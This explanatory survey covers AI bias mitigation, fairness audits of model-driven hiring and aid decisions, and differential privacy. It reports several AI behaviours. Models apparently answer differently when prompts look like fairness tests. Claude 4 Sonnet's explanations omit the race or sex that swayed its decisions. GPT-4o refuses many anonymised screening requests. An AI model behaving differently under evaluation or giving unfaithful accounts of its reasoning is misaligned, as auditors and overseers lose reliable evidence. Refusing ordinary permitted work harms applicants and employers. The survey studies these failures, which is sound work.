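Here *a* is the better answer and *b* the worse, π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before this training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the model twice as likely to give *a* and half as likely to give *b*, and β is 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

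Lan and colleagues credit several preference methods, including one called BiasDPO, with reducing social bias. They object that the pairs of answers used for training are expensive to label, and that one fixed set does not suit models with different faults, or other languages and cultures. These methods can also teach only the distinctions that the people or programs labelling the answers notice.

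Unlearning uses only the half of this loss that concerns the worse answer. Liu and colleagues train a model to make stereotyped sentences less likely, learn the matching anti-stereotypes, and keep its predictions on unrelated text unchanged. When the score for one kind of bias drops below 50, their program swaps the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences so that the model does not acquire the opposite preference. Llama 3 8B's stereotype score fell from 67.7 to 51.7, while its score for telling sensible sentences from irrelevant ones fell by only 0.4 points.

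They compared this with BiasEdit, a model-editing method in which small additional networks calculate changes to selected numbers in the model. BiasEdit overshot the target stereotype score of 50, reaching 45.2, and lowered the model's language score by 26 points. A company that looked only at how far the two stereotype scores are from 50 would miss most of the difference between these methods.

Liu and colleagues trained and tested on separate parts of StereoSet, so their model might have learned the style of the test. But its scores on CrowS-Pairs, which they did not use in training, also moved close to 50. For religion, the score fell from 74.3 to 52.4. This is good evidence that the change reaches beyond one set of items, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, because in both benchmarks the model chooses between ready-made sentences.

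### Instructions in the prompt

Most companies that build products on a language model cannot retrain it, but they can prompt it to be fair. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prompts stop a model's biases from carrying over into a task. The test used 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. The pronoun can refer to only one of the occupations in half of the sentences, and to either in the other half. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often a model matched the occupation to the pronoun "he" than to "she". The bias score is the average size of these gaps, and the ideal score is 0.

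Across four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, the gaps in the probabilities assigned to possible next words had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the gaps in answers to multiple-choice questions. The correlation persisted even when the prompt included 100 worked examples that all went against the stereotype.

The correlation shows whether the pattern of stereotypes persists, and the bias score shows how strong it is. A prompt can therefore reduce bias even when the correlation is high. If it halved the gap for every occupation, the correlation would be 1. In Llama 3 70B, the bias score was 22 per cent by the first measurement and 10 per cent when the model simply answered questions.

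The next test compared prompts designed to reduce bias. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B.

| Prompt | Bias score | Correlation with the original gaps |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| Model explains possible stereotypes, then answers | 29.0% | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders first, original terms afterwards | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| Opposite stereotypes, stated about "most" people | 9.3% | −0.47 |

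The plain instruction did little, and asking the model to reflect on stereotypes made the results slightly worse. The last prompt worked by adding false generalisations, such as that most flutists are men and most drummers are women. Adding harmless sentences like "all people are alive" did not help, so the content mattered. When the prompt said "all" instead of "most", the model's accuracy on sentences that fit the usual stereotypes fell from 98 to 80 per cent.

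None of these prompts worked in all four models. The placeholder method left correlations of 0.88 or more in the other three models, and the opposite stereotypes left a correlation of 0.87 in Falcon 40B. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with stronger reasoning respond better, but four models are too few to establish that. They conclude that developers should correct the base model, which is sensible advice for the few companies that train base models. Everyone else still has to test their own prompts.

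### Effects on groups nobody targeted

A remedy for one stereotype can alter others, because a model does not store gender, race and religion separately. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four techniques to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They aimed each technique at gender, race, religion and profession in turn, and measured all four kinds of bias in each of the 160 experiments.

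| Technique | Experiments in which the targeted stereotype score fell |
|---|---|
| BiasEdit | 72.5% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 45.0% |
| Projection in the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Projection in one layer | 35.0% |

A change that moved scores at random would lower them in about half of the experiments, so only BiasEdit did clearly better than chance. It was also trained on StereoSet items, and its effects varied the most from model to model. Any fall in the score counted as a success, even one to below 50.

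Chand and colleagues also used StereoSet's combined score, which rewards both balance and good language. The score improved significantly for the targeted category in 20.6 per cent of the experiments, and got significantly worse for untargeted categories in 31.5 per cent of the measurements. It often fell for the targeted category too. For example, techniques aimed at profession lowered the combined score for profession by 3.2 points on average.

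The combined score also falls when a model's language gets worse, and smaller models lost the most language ability, so the models did not necessarily become more prejudiced in all 31.5 per cent of cases. The results for religion are especially unstable because the test had only 78 items on it, and a different answer to one item moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points.

Lan and colleagues found the opposite spillover. When they trained models only on gender and race, scores for religion, nationality, physical appearance and socio-economic status also moved towards balance. The two findings are compatible if a model's representations of these groups are connected, since changing one could then help or hurt the rest. Fine-tuning may do less damage than subtracting a direction because it lets the rest of the model adjust, but the studies used different models and methods, so we can't tell from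 them whether it does. Developers therefore have to measure the effect on other groups each time.

### Prejudice against a dialect

The tests so far all name the group or use a pronoun, but people also reveal their group by how they write. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models prompts that contained texts in African American English or Standard American English but never mentioned race, then compared what the models predicted about the writers.

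The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial, the models chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in that dialect. Larger models were no better. Training on human feedback improved what models said about Black people when a prompt named them, but did not remove the prejudice against the dialect, so the gap between the two grew.

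One would expect this if the people giving feedback reacted to open racism but did not compare answers across dialects. The programs that stand in for human judges during training may add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which such programs often preferred mainstream English and were about 4 per cent less accurate on texts in African American English.

Newer models are still biased against African American English. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model from OpenAI on 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. The models rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. When they rated tweets one at a time, all three favoured standard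 English, though the effect was small or moderate for most traits. The effect for articulateness was among the largest, at 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations.

When a prompt contained both versions of a tweet, the gaps grew, and DeepSeek-V3's effects were about 52 per cent larger on average. A recruiter who asks a model to rank candidates is also asking it to compare texts, so tests that show one text at a time may understate the problem. In the side-by-side test, labelling each tweet's dialect widened the gap further for two of the models. This differs from Hofmann and colleagues' result for prompts that name a race, perhaps because safety training covers statements about Black people more thoroughly than statements about a dialect.

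Kondapally and colleagues tried a counterfactual remedy on Llama 3.1, fine-tuning it to give each tweet in African American English the score it had already given the standard version. When the model rated single tweets, this reduced the difference in scores between dialects for about half of the traits and increased it for others. The remedy was less reliable when the model rated both versions side by side. Prompts asking for fair ratings sometimes did better there, but their results varied from run to run.

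The most encouraging result comes from splitting the work between several copies of a model. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026), one copy answers, a second looks for assumptions that the text does not support, and a third rewrites the answer. The test used 15 pairs of sentences and eight tasks, such as suggesting a job or a name for the writer. Another language model rated the bias in each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for African American English.

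| Method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| "You are an unbiased linguistic analyst" | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Step-by-step reasoning about bias | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| Critique and revision | 0.38 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose between "software engineer" and "janitor" with no remedy applied, it picked "janitor" for 14 of the 15 writers in African American English and 8 of the 15 in standard English. Critique and revision left the smallest gap between the dialects in all three models, while the other two methods widened the gap in Llama 3.2.

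The study is too small to rank the methods precisely. Each average covers 120 answers whose ratings vary widely, so chance could easily explain the difference between 0.38 and 0.67. The judge may have the same biases as the models. Some of the pairs are also not quite the same statement in two dialects. One pairs "exhausted" with "tired as hell", and another differs by a single letter. Still, the advantage over step-by-step reasoning in Llama 3.2 is large, and a company can add a critic without access to the model's internals, though this requires running the model three times.

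### Adding diversity to images

Image generators have similar faults. If a user asks for a picture of a doctor, a generator may draw a white man almost every time. One remedy is to have other software rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it, so that "a doctor" might become "a South Asian woman who is a doctor". Another is to fine-tune the image model for diversity. The developer trains it on a more balanced set of pictures, or penalises it when the mix of people it draws departs from a target, such as equal numbers of women and men.

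Both remedies require someone to choose a target, and either can apply that target where it does not belong. In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of Nazi soldiers received images of soldiers of several races. Google soon stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) attributes the images to a systematic effort to enforce diversity regardless of what the user had asked for.

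Suppose a rule rewrites each image request by adding one of four racial groups, chosen at random. If users make 100 requests for a doctor, the rule produces about 25 pictures of each group, and none of them is false, because the users left the doctor's race open. If they make 100 requests for a group of people who were nearly all white, the rule makes about 75 of the pictures misleading. The rule has the same effect on the numbers in both cases, so judging whether the result is acceptable requires knowing what the request means.

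Kong's argument that even accurate stereotypes can do harm supports showing more women as doctors than would be statistically accurate. That argument does not extend to the pictures of Nazi soldiers, where a remedy for one representational harm caused another. Those pictures hid the fact that the regime ranked people by race, so they fit Corvi and colleagues' definition of erasure, which includes making a hierarchy look simpler than it was.

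### When equal treatment is the error

Difference awareness is the ability to treat groups differently when the facts or the purpose call for it. Most of the remedies above work against it because they aim to make a model respond the same way whichever group a prompt mentions. A model that always did so would suggest ovarian cancer as readily for a man as for a woman. Bolukbasi and colleagues guarded against this with a simple list of words that should keep their gender, and the altered embedding still paired "she" with ovarian cancer and "he" with prostate cancer. Large language models need a similar safeguard for whole situations, which are much harder to list than words.

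Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, distinguish the view that a fair system should behave identically towards all groups from the view that its behaviour should vary. They studied companion chatbots that take on a racial identity. If a chatbot answers the same way whatever race it takes on, it may be defaulting to the manners of the dominant group, which would be a kind of erasure.

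Variation brings stereotypes back, however. Meta ran a chatbot profile called Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of two", who talked about fried chicken and collard greens, and critics called her a caricature. Wang and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to companions in three models. Asian male characters scored as more submissive than white ones in all three, although the prompts had specified only their race. The researchers also interviewed twelve users, who disagreed about which portrayals were meaningful and which were stereotypes. Some disliked open references to race but still expected answers with a distinctive cultural background.

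Remedies for erasure are less developed than remedies for stereotypes. A benchmark can list stereotyped sentences but not everything a model leaves out. Kiden and colleagues ran workshops with 59 people from 19 countries on how to judge pictures of their cultures. The researchers concluded that members of a culture should do the judging, and that an evaluation should record their disagreements instead of averaging them. Such an evaluation takes far more work than an automatic score, and its results go out of date as models and cultures change.

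One cause of the erasure of African American English is its scarcity in training text. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, the dialect makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents in major datasets, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. Less aggressive filters would therefore be a reasonable first step.

But ignorance of the dialect is only part of the explanation. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) reports that recent models could recognise its features but overwhelmingly replied in mainstream English when asked to continue a conversation. A version of Google's Gemini Flash that reasons before answering used fewer of the dialect's features than the version that does not. The prompts for this task never mentioned dialect, so an explicit instruction might change the result. *LLMs Silently Correct African American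 English* (2026) proposes activation steering, which adjusts a model's hidden states as it runs.

Many speakers may not want a model to imitate their dialect. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English preferred a model that used standard English, and participants called the imitations "unnatural" and "a mockery". Replies in standard English may therefore be what these users want. That preference does not justify a model changing the dialect in someone's own poem or letter without being asked, because doing so replaces the writer's words.

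## Does debiasing a language model make its decisions fair?

Lowering a language model's stereotype score does not necessarily change which applicants it selects for a job interview. Benchmarks such as StereoSet compare the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, while an employer uses the model to choose between people. For years researchers assumed that bias in sentence probabilities would predict bias in these decisions, but few tested this.

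### From associations to decisions

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested the assumption on word embeddings. They measured associations with a standard test of, for example, whether words for men lie closer to career words and words for women closer to family words. They then strengthened or weakened these associations and used the embeddings in two applications, one that works out whom a pronoun refers to and one that detects hate speech. If the associations caused the applications' errors, the gaps in performance between groups should have grown and shrunk with them. This happened in a handful of set-ups, but most showed no correlation or a negative one.

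Part of the reason may be that the association test and the applications used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with matching words and found moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation between a model's internal bias and its behaviour in an application disappeared when the researchers measured the internal bias on a different dataset.

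The same gap appears in language models much newer than word embeddings. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an upper-class family. The models had to divide 100 points among types of university or school that a person with a given surname might have attended. They gave the prestigious types between 6 and 62 points more for upper-class surnames than for common ones. The models then scored fictional candidates for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, and each candidate appeared under both kinds of surname.

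Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest difference in associations, at 62 points, but its scores for candidates differed by only 0.01 points on average. In five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The correlation between association and decision across models was 0.20, but eight models are too few to distinguish this from zero. The candidates' files contained clear evidence of their merits, so a surname may matter more where the evidence is weaker.

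A company therefore can't infer from a lower stereotype score that its shortlists have become fairer. Conversely, a model that scores candidates evenly may still describe people with certain surnames as privileged.

### Scores and shortlists

Even an audit of decisions can miss a disparity if it averages over all applicants, because an employer with three interviews to offer will interview only the three ranked highest. Suppose a model scores four applicants from each of two groups.

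| | Scores | Average score | Interviews, if the top three get one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.30 | 0.78 | 3 |
| Group B | 0.80, 0.79, 0.78, 0.75 | 0.78 | 0 |

The average scores are equal, but three quarters of group A get an interview and nobody in group B does. One very low score in group A pulls down the group's average, which hides the advantage of the other three members.

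Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, therefore distinguish a model's predictions from the decisions people make with them. They propose a measure based on ranks, the rank-biserial correlation. Take every possible pair of one applicant from group A and one from group B. If *f* is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the applicant from A, and *u* the share in which it prefers the applicant from B, then

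RB = *f* − *u*

The correlation is 1 if everyone in A ranks above everyone in B, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 if neither group tends to outrank the other. The example has 16 pairs. Each of the top three applicants in A outranks all four in B, which makes 12 pairs, and the last applicant in A ranks below all four, which makes the other 4. The correlation is therefore 12/16 − 4/16 = 0.5.

Cyberey and colleagues tested the rank-biserial correlation on résumés for four real job adverts, with names suggesting eight combinations of sex and race. A model estimated how likely each candidate was to suit the job, and a simulated employer selected the one or two highest-scoring candidates from a pool with one from each group. Across ten models, this measure had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual gap in selection rates, which is what demographic parity concerns. The difference in average scores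 had a correlation of only 0.13 with that gap. The usual measures also tended to rank some of the more biased models as fairer.

In a second task, grading essays, the average gap did nearly as well as the rank-biserial correlation (0.89 against 0.94). Cyberey and colleagues suggest this is because the essay grades were spread more evenly than the résumé scores, which included more extreme values. The models they tested, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, are now old, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

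The rank-biserial correlation unsurprisingly predicts selection when both are based on the same ranks, but it can mislead when there are few places. If group A's scores were 0.95, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and group B's all fell between 0.40 and 0.95, the correlation would be −0.5, yet an employer with one interview to offer would give it to someone in A. An employer who knows how many people it will interview should calculate the selection gap directly.

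Small average differences also matter more when selection is strict. Suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve, and one group's average is a tenth of a standard deviation higher. A cut-off that accepts 50 per cent of the lower-scoring group accepts 54 per cent of the other. If the cut-off accepts only 1 per cent of the lower-scoring group, it accepts 1.3 per cent of the other, a rate 30 per cent higher. Abdullah X treated differences smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation as practically equivalent to zero, which is reasonable for a lenient cut-off but not for a strict one.

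### What hiring audits have found

Researchers have studied hiring more than any other decision, partly because vendors already sell software for it (one of them, Workday, faces a discrimination lawsuit). Most audits submit identical applications under names that suggest different races or sexes, a method borrowed from economists' studies of human employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. The models answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for real entry-level jobs. The table shows some of the gaps in interview rates, in percentage points, including those from a similar test for sex. A positive number means white or male candidates got more interviews.

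| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.1 | +0.1 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white candidates by slightly more than large American employers did in a field experiment. Every later model either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 points. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap overall, 5.8 points in favour of women. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations of models, though only one model represents the older generation. They regard a preference in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

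Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They suspect the cause is the training developers add to correct bias. If so, debiasing changed decisions but overcorrected. The timing in Gao and colleagues' results fits this explanation but does not prove it, because developers changed much else between 2023 and 2024.

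A model may favour women on one question and men on another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) showed models the same résumés under different names and asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Women received higher ratings and were 14 per cent more likely to be hired, but most of the models offered them lower pay. Across all industries the pay gap was under three cents in the dollar. The experiments come from a 2024 thesis and used models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about current systems. GPT-4 and Gemini were already exceptions to the pattern on pay.

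The lower offers might reflect salaries in the training text, where women earn less than men, but the study did not test this. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) looked at pay in more detail, using twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of sex and ethnicity. All five models they tested estimated salaries 1 to 2.8 per cent higher for the male versions. The jobs the models recommended differed only slightly by sex.

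But the male and female versions also described the candidates differently. For example, one man was "technical" and the matching woman was "understanding". When Keita and colleagues gave both sexes the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronoun still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where the effect was detectable, it explained about a third to three fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions explained the rest. An employer who removed only the names would therefore leave much of this gap in place. The models in the study include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and most are several generations old.

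### Why audits contradict each other

Some audits report that models favour minorities, and others report the opposite, sometimes for the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) argues that the format of the test can produce such contradictions. Lukk gave 14 models 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, with names suggesting the claimant's race and sex. The models either rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several together, or divided $10,000 among them.

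In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.07 places lower than white claimants, or one place lower in every fifteen rankings. The rankings showed no clear difference between Black and white claimants. An auditor who used only ratings would conclude that the models favoured Asian claimants, the opposite of what the rankings show.

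A second effect appeared when the models divided the money. In transparent tests, the requests in a prompt were identical except for the names. In disguised tests, the claimants' circumstances differed too, and Lukk balanced them so that each race appeared with each story equally often across all the prompts. The typical model split the money equally in every transparent test of race but in only 2 per cent of the disguised ones. The average racial gap was $36 in the transparent tests and $121 in the disguised ones.

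With four claimants, an equal share is $2,500, so the $121 gap is about 5 per cent of a share. It also averages the sizes of the gaps regardless of their direction. Random variation raises such an average, and a model that always splits the money equally has no such variation. The difference between $36 and $121 therefore probably overstates how much prejudice the transparent tests miss. Blame had a much larger effect. The models gave claimants whose trouble had an outside cause $469 more than claimants who had brought it on themselves.

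Question format can't explain every contradiction, because some earlier audits disagree even though they all rated applicants one at a time. They also used different models, names and prompts. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage, sending 40,726 requests to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

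It did not appear. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 36 differences between groups was statistically significant. Black applicants still gained about 0.05 points in the ratings, roughly half Lukk's figure. For hiring, a larger follow-up ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants, but the data for lending and triage could not rule it out. Vohra and Ravikiran let the models declare ties, so a test that forces a strict order might give a different result.

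Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places. This was more than any demographic difference in the rankings, although the two estimates are too uncertain to establish that position has the larger effect. An employer who submits applications in alphabetical order could therefore favor people whose surnames come early in the alphabet. Shuffling the list for each request would prevent this with little effort.

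### When a model can recognise the test

Lukk suggests that the equal splits may occur because models recognise an obvious test and give the socially acceptable answer. The models may instead have learned the right response to this type of prompt without inferring its purpose, or they may be correct to treat identical requests identically. Lukk points out that models rarely split the money equally when otherwise identical claimants differed in how their trouble arose. But the cause of someone's trouble can be relevant to how much help they should get, whereas race is not.

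Vohra and Ravikiran made a better comparison by asking models to rank applications that were identical except for race, and others that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models declared a tie every time in both cases, so ties are not a special response to race. But the result is not conclusive, because when asked about the prompts' purpose, the models described both kinds as fairness or bias tests 89 per cent of the time, compared with only 2 per cent for the disguised prompts.

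Asking models about a prompt's purpose in multiple-choice form can distort their answers. In this format, the models labelled 70 per cent of the disguised prompts as fairness tests, but they also gave that label to 74 per cent of prompts that contained no difference between groups. An auditor who used only the multiple-choice version would have concluded that the disguise had failed.

Changing a prompt's wording gives more direct evidence. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies a different kind of bias, found that models' own values affected their answers much less when the prompt said they were being evaluated. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models to choose pronouns for people with features such as long hair or a moustache. Prompts that mentioned gender or looked like test questions made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Some of these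 prompts asked for a "gendered pronoun", which changes the question as well as revealing its purpose. Gao and Kreiss do not claim that the models knew they were being tested. Whether or not they knew, a test is a poor guide to ordinary use if models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

### Realistic prompts and edited activations

Prompts used by real employers contain far more than a name and a résumé. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no gap between groups when they used simple prompts that told models not to discriminate. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates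 with the same résumés. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11.

Across all the tests, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points and always favoured Black or female candidates, even though the prompts still contained the instructions against bias. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description did not reduce the gaps. Asking the models to reason before answering removed them, but they came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

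Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. It did not mention race or sex in any of its explanations for these decisions, so reading its reasoning would not have alerted an employer.

The remedy that worked was to edit the models' hidden states, also called activations. Like the projection method for stereotypes, affine editing starts with a direction that separates two groups, but it moves each activation to the midpoint between the groups instead of to zero. For race, the steps in each layer are as follows:

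1. Run texts about Black and white people through the model and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction *u*.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and call the midpoint *b*.
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace every activation *h* with *h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

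Suppose activations average 2 along *u* for texts about Black people and 6 for texts about white people. Activations at 2.5 and 5.5 both move to the midpoint, 4, so later layers can no longer use this direction to tell them apart. Projection would move both to 0, well outside the range the model normally produces. In early trials, setting the value to zero left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

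Karvonen and Marks edited the directions for race and sex together in four open models, and all the gaps fell below 2.5 points, most of them below 1. They derived the directions from artificial texts in which names or explicit statements indicated each person's group, but the edit also worked when the only clue was membership of a historically Black college's alumni group. This is good evidence that the edit removes more than a reaction to particular names.

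The edit lowered scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings without bias, the share of candidates that the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. The edit requires access to the model's internals, so an employer who rents a closed model cannot apply it, though the model's developer could. The developer would also need to limit the edit to tasks such as screening job candidates, since a person's sex is relevant to many medical questions.

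These are 2025 models, and newer ones may behave better. Two studies of models available in mid-2026, one by Vohra and Ravikiran and one by Abdullah X, found small differences or none. But neither study added company details to its prompts, and the older models also looked fair when Karvonen and Marks used simple prompts. The newer results therefore do not show that newer models are fair when given realistic prompts.

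### Instructions and missing names

Employers who can't edit a model can still change the text they give it. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested this approach in Japan, where women hold only about 11 per cent of managerial positions. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and submitted each under male and female names to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. The models scored the résumés 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale under female names. Telling the models in Japanese to ignore the candidate's name and sex had no significant effect overall.

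Removing the names eliminated almost the whole difference, because the model then received the same text for the man and the woman. Real résumés contain other clues, such as colleges and clubs, and Karvonen and Marks found that these can bring a gap back. GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused 42 per cent of the requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name. An employer who did not check for refusals could lose applicants.

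Audits with matched résumés also cannot detect unfairness that comes from real differences between résumés. A model that marks down anyone with a two-year career break would give the same score to a man and a woman with identical breaks, so it would pass the audit. Neither removing names nor editing activations would change its scores much. It would still reject more mothers than fathers if more mothers take such breaks. To tell whether this violates equal opportunity, the employer would need to know which rejected applicants could have done the job well.

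## Can privacy loss and abuse through synthetic media be prevented?

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, including people's addresses and identity numbers. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much anyone can learn from a model about a single record in its training data. Developers can prove this limit in advance, whereas a company that audits a hiring model learns only how the model treated the résumés in the audit.

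### Differential privacy

Let *d* be a dataset and *d*′ the same dataset without one person's record. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Let *A*(*d*) be the model that training on *d* happens to produce, and *O* any set of possible models. Training is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and for every *O*,

P(*A*(*d*) ∈ *O*) ≤ e^ε × P(*A*(*d*′) ∈ *O*) + δ

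In differential privacy, ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the output, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions to that limit. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) describes differential privacy as an approximation to letting each person opt out.

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a hospital used Ana's record to train a model of a rare disease. Ignoring δ, seeing the model can multiply the insurer's odds that her record was used by at most e^ε. The table shows how certain the insurer could become.

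| ε | e^ε | Starting from 50% | Starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 10 | 22,026 | Over 99.99% | 96% |

These are upper limits, and a real attack may reveal much less. But at an ε of 10, the proof alone guarantees Ana almost no protection.

### Training with a privacy budget

The standard method comes from Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. It changes ordinary training, in which a program repeatedly computes a gradient (a list of numbers showing how the loss would change with each parameter) and adjusts the model accordingly:

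1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a fixed bound, shrink it to that bound.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to the bound, and divide by the batch size.
5. Adjust the parameters.
6. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop when the total reaches the chosen ε.

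With a bound of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8). One unusual record therefore cannot move the model far, and the noise hides most of the movement it does cause. The simplest way to track the total privacy loss is to add the losses from each step, so 100 steps at 0.1 each would add up to 10. Abadi and colleagues devised a way to prove a smaller total for the same noise, which made the method practical for large networks.

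### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee compares two training sets, so it does not cover what a user types later. If a woman asks a chatbot about nausea and prenatal vitamins, the model may infer that she is pregnant. It learned that pattern from other people's text and would make the same inference even if the training data contained nothing she had written. The same is true of a model that guesses a writer's race from dialect.

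Repetition also weakens the protection. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with 1 billion parameters, trained privately from the start with an ε of at most 2. That limit applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) rather than to each person. Repeated sequences count separately, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies, the factor in the table rises from e² (about 7) to e¹⁴ (about 1.2 million). The proof gives no useful protection to someone whose address appears on hundreds of web pages.

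### The cost in accuracy

Clipping and noise do the most damage to what a model learns from rare examples. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured this with images of handwritten digits, cutting the number of eights from 5,851 to 500 and leaving about 6,000 of each other digit.

| Training | Accuracy on twos | Accuracy on eights |
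|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 97% |
| Private (ε = 6.2) | 98% | 77% |

With clipping alone or noise alone, accuracy on eights fell only to 93 per cent, so most of the damage came from combining them. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights. The model was bad at recognising them, so their gradients still had a norm of about 110 at the end of training, compared with 11 for common digits. Clipping reduced both to 1, and the few eights then had too little influence to stand out from the noise.

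Private training also reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces in a gender classifier, and more for tweets in African American English in a sentiment classifier. The imbalances in these tests were extreme and partly artificial, such as 500 darker-skinned faces among 30,000. But the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists amplifying existing biases among the method's weaknesses.

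The usual remedies for unequal accuracy are hard to apply when a model is trained privately. Drawing rare examples more often, or giving them more weight, increases the influence of individual records, which invalidates the privacy calculation. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that larger batches narrowed the accuracy gap but used up more of the privacy budget. A hospital could therefore have to choose between protecting a small group's records and diagnosing that group accurately.

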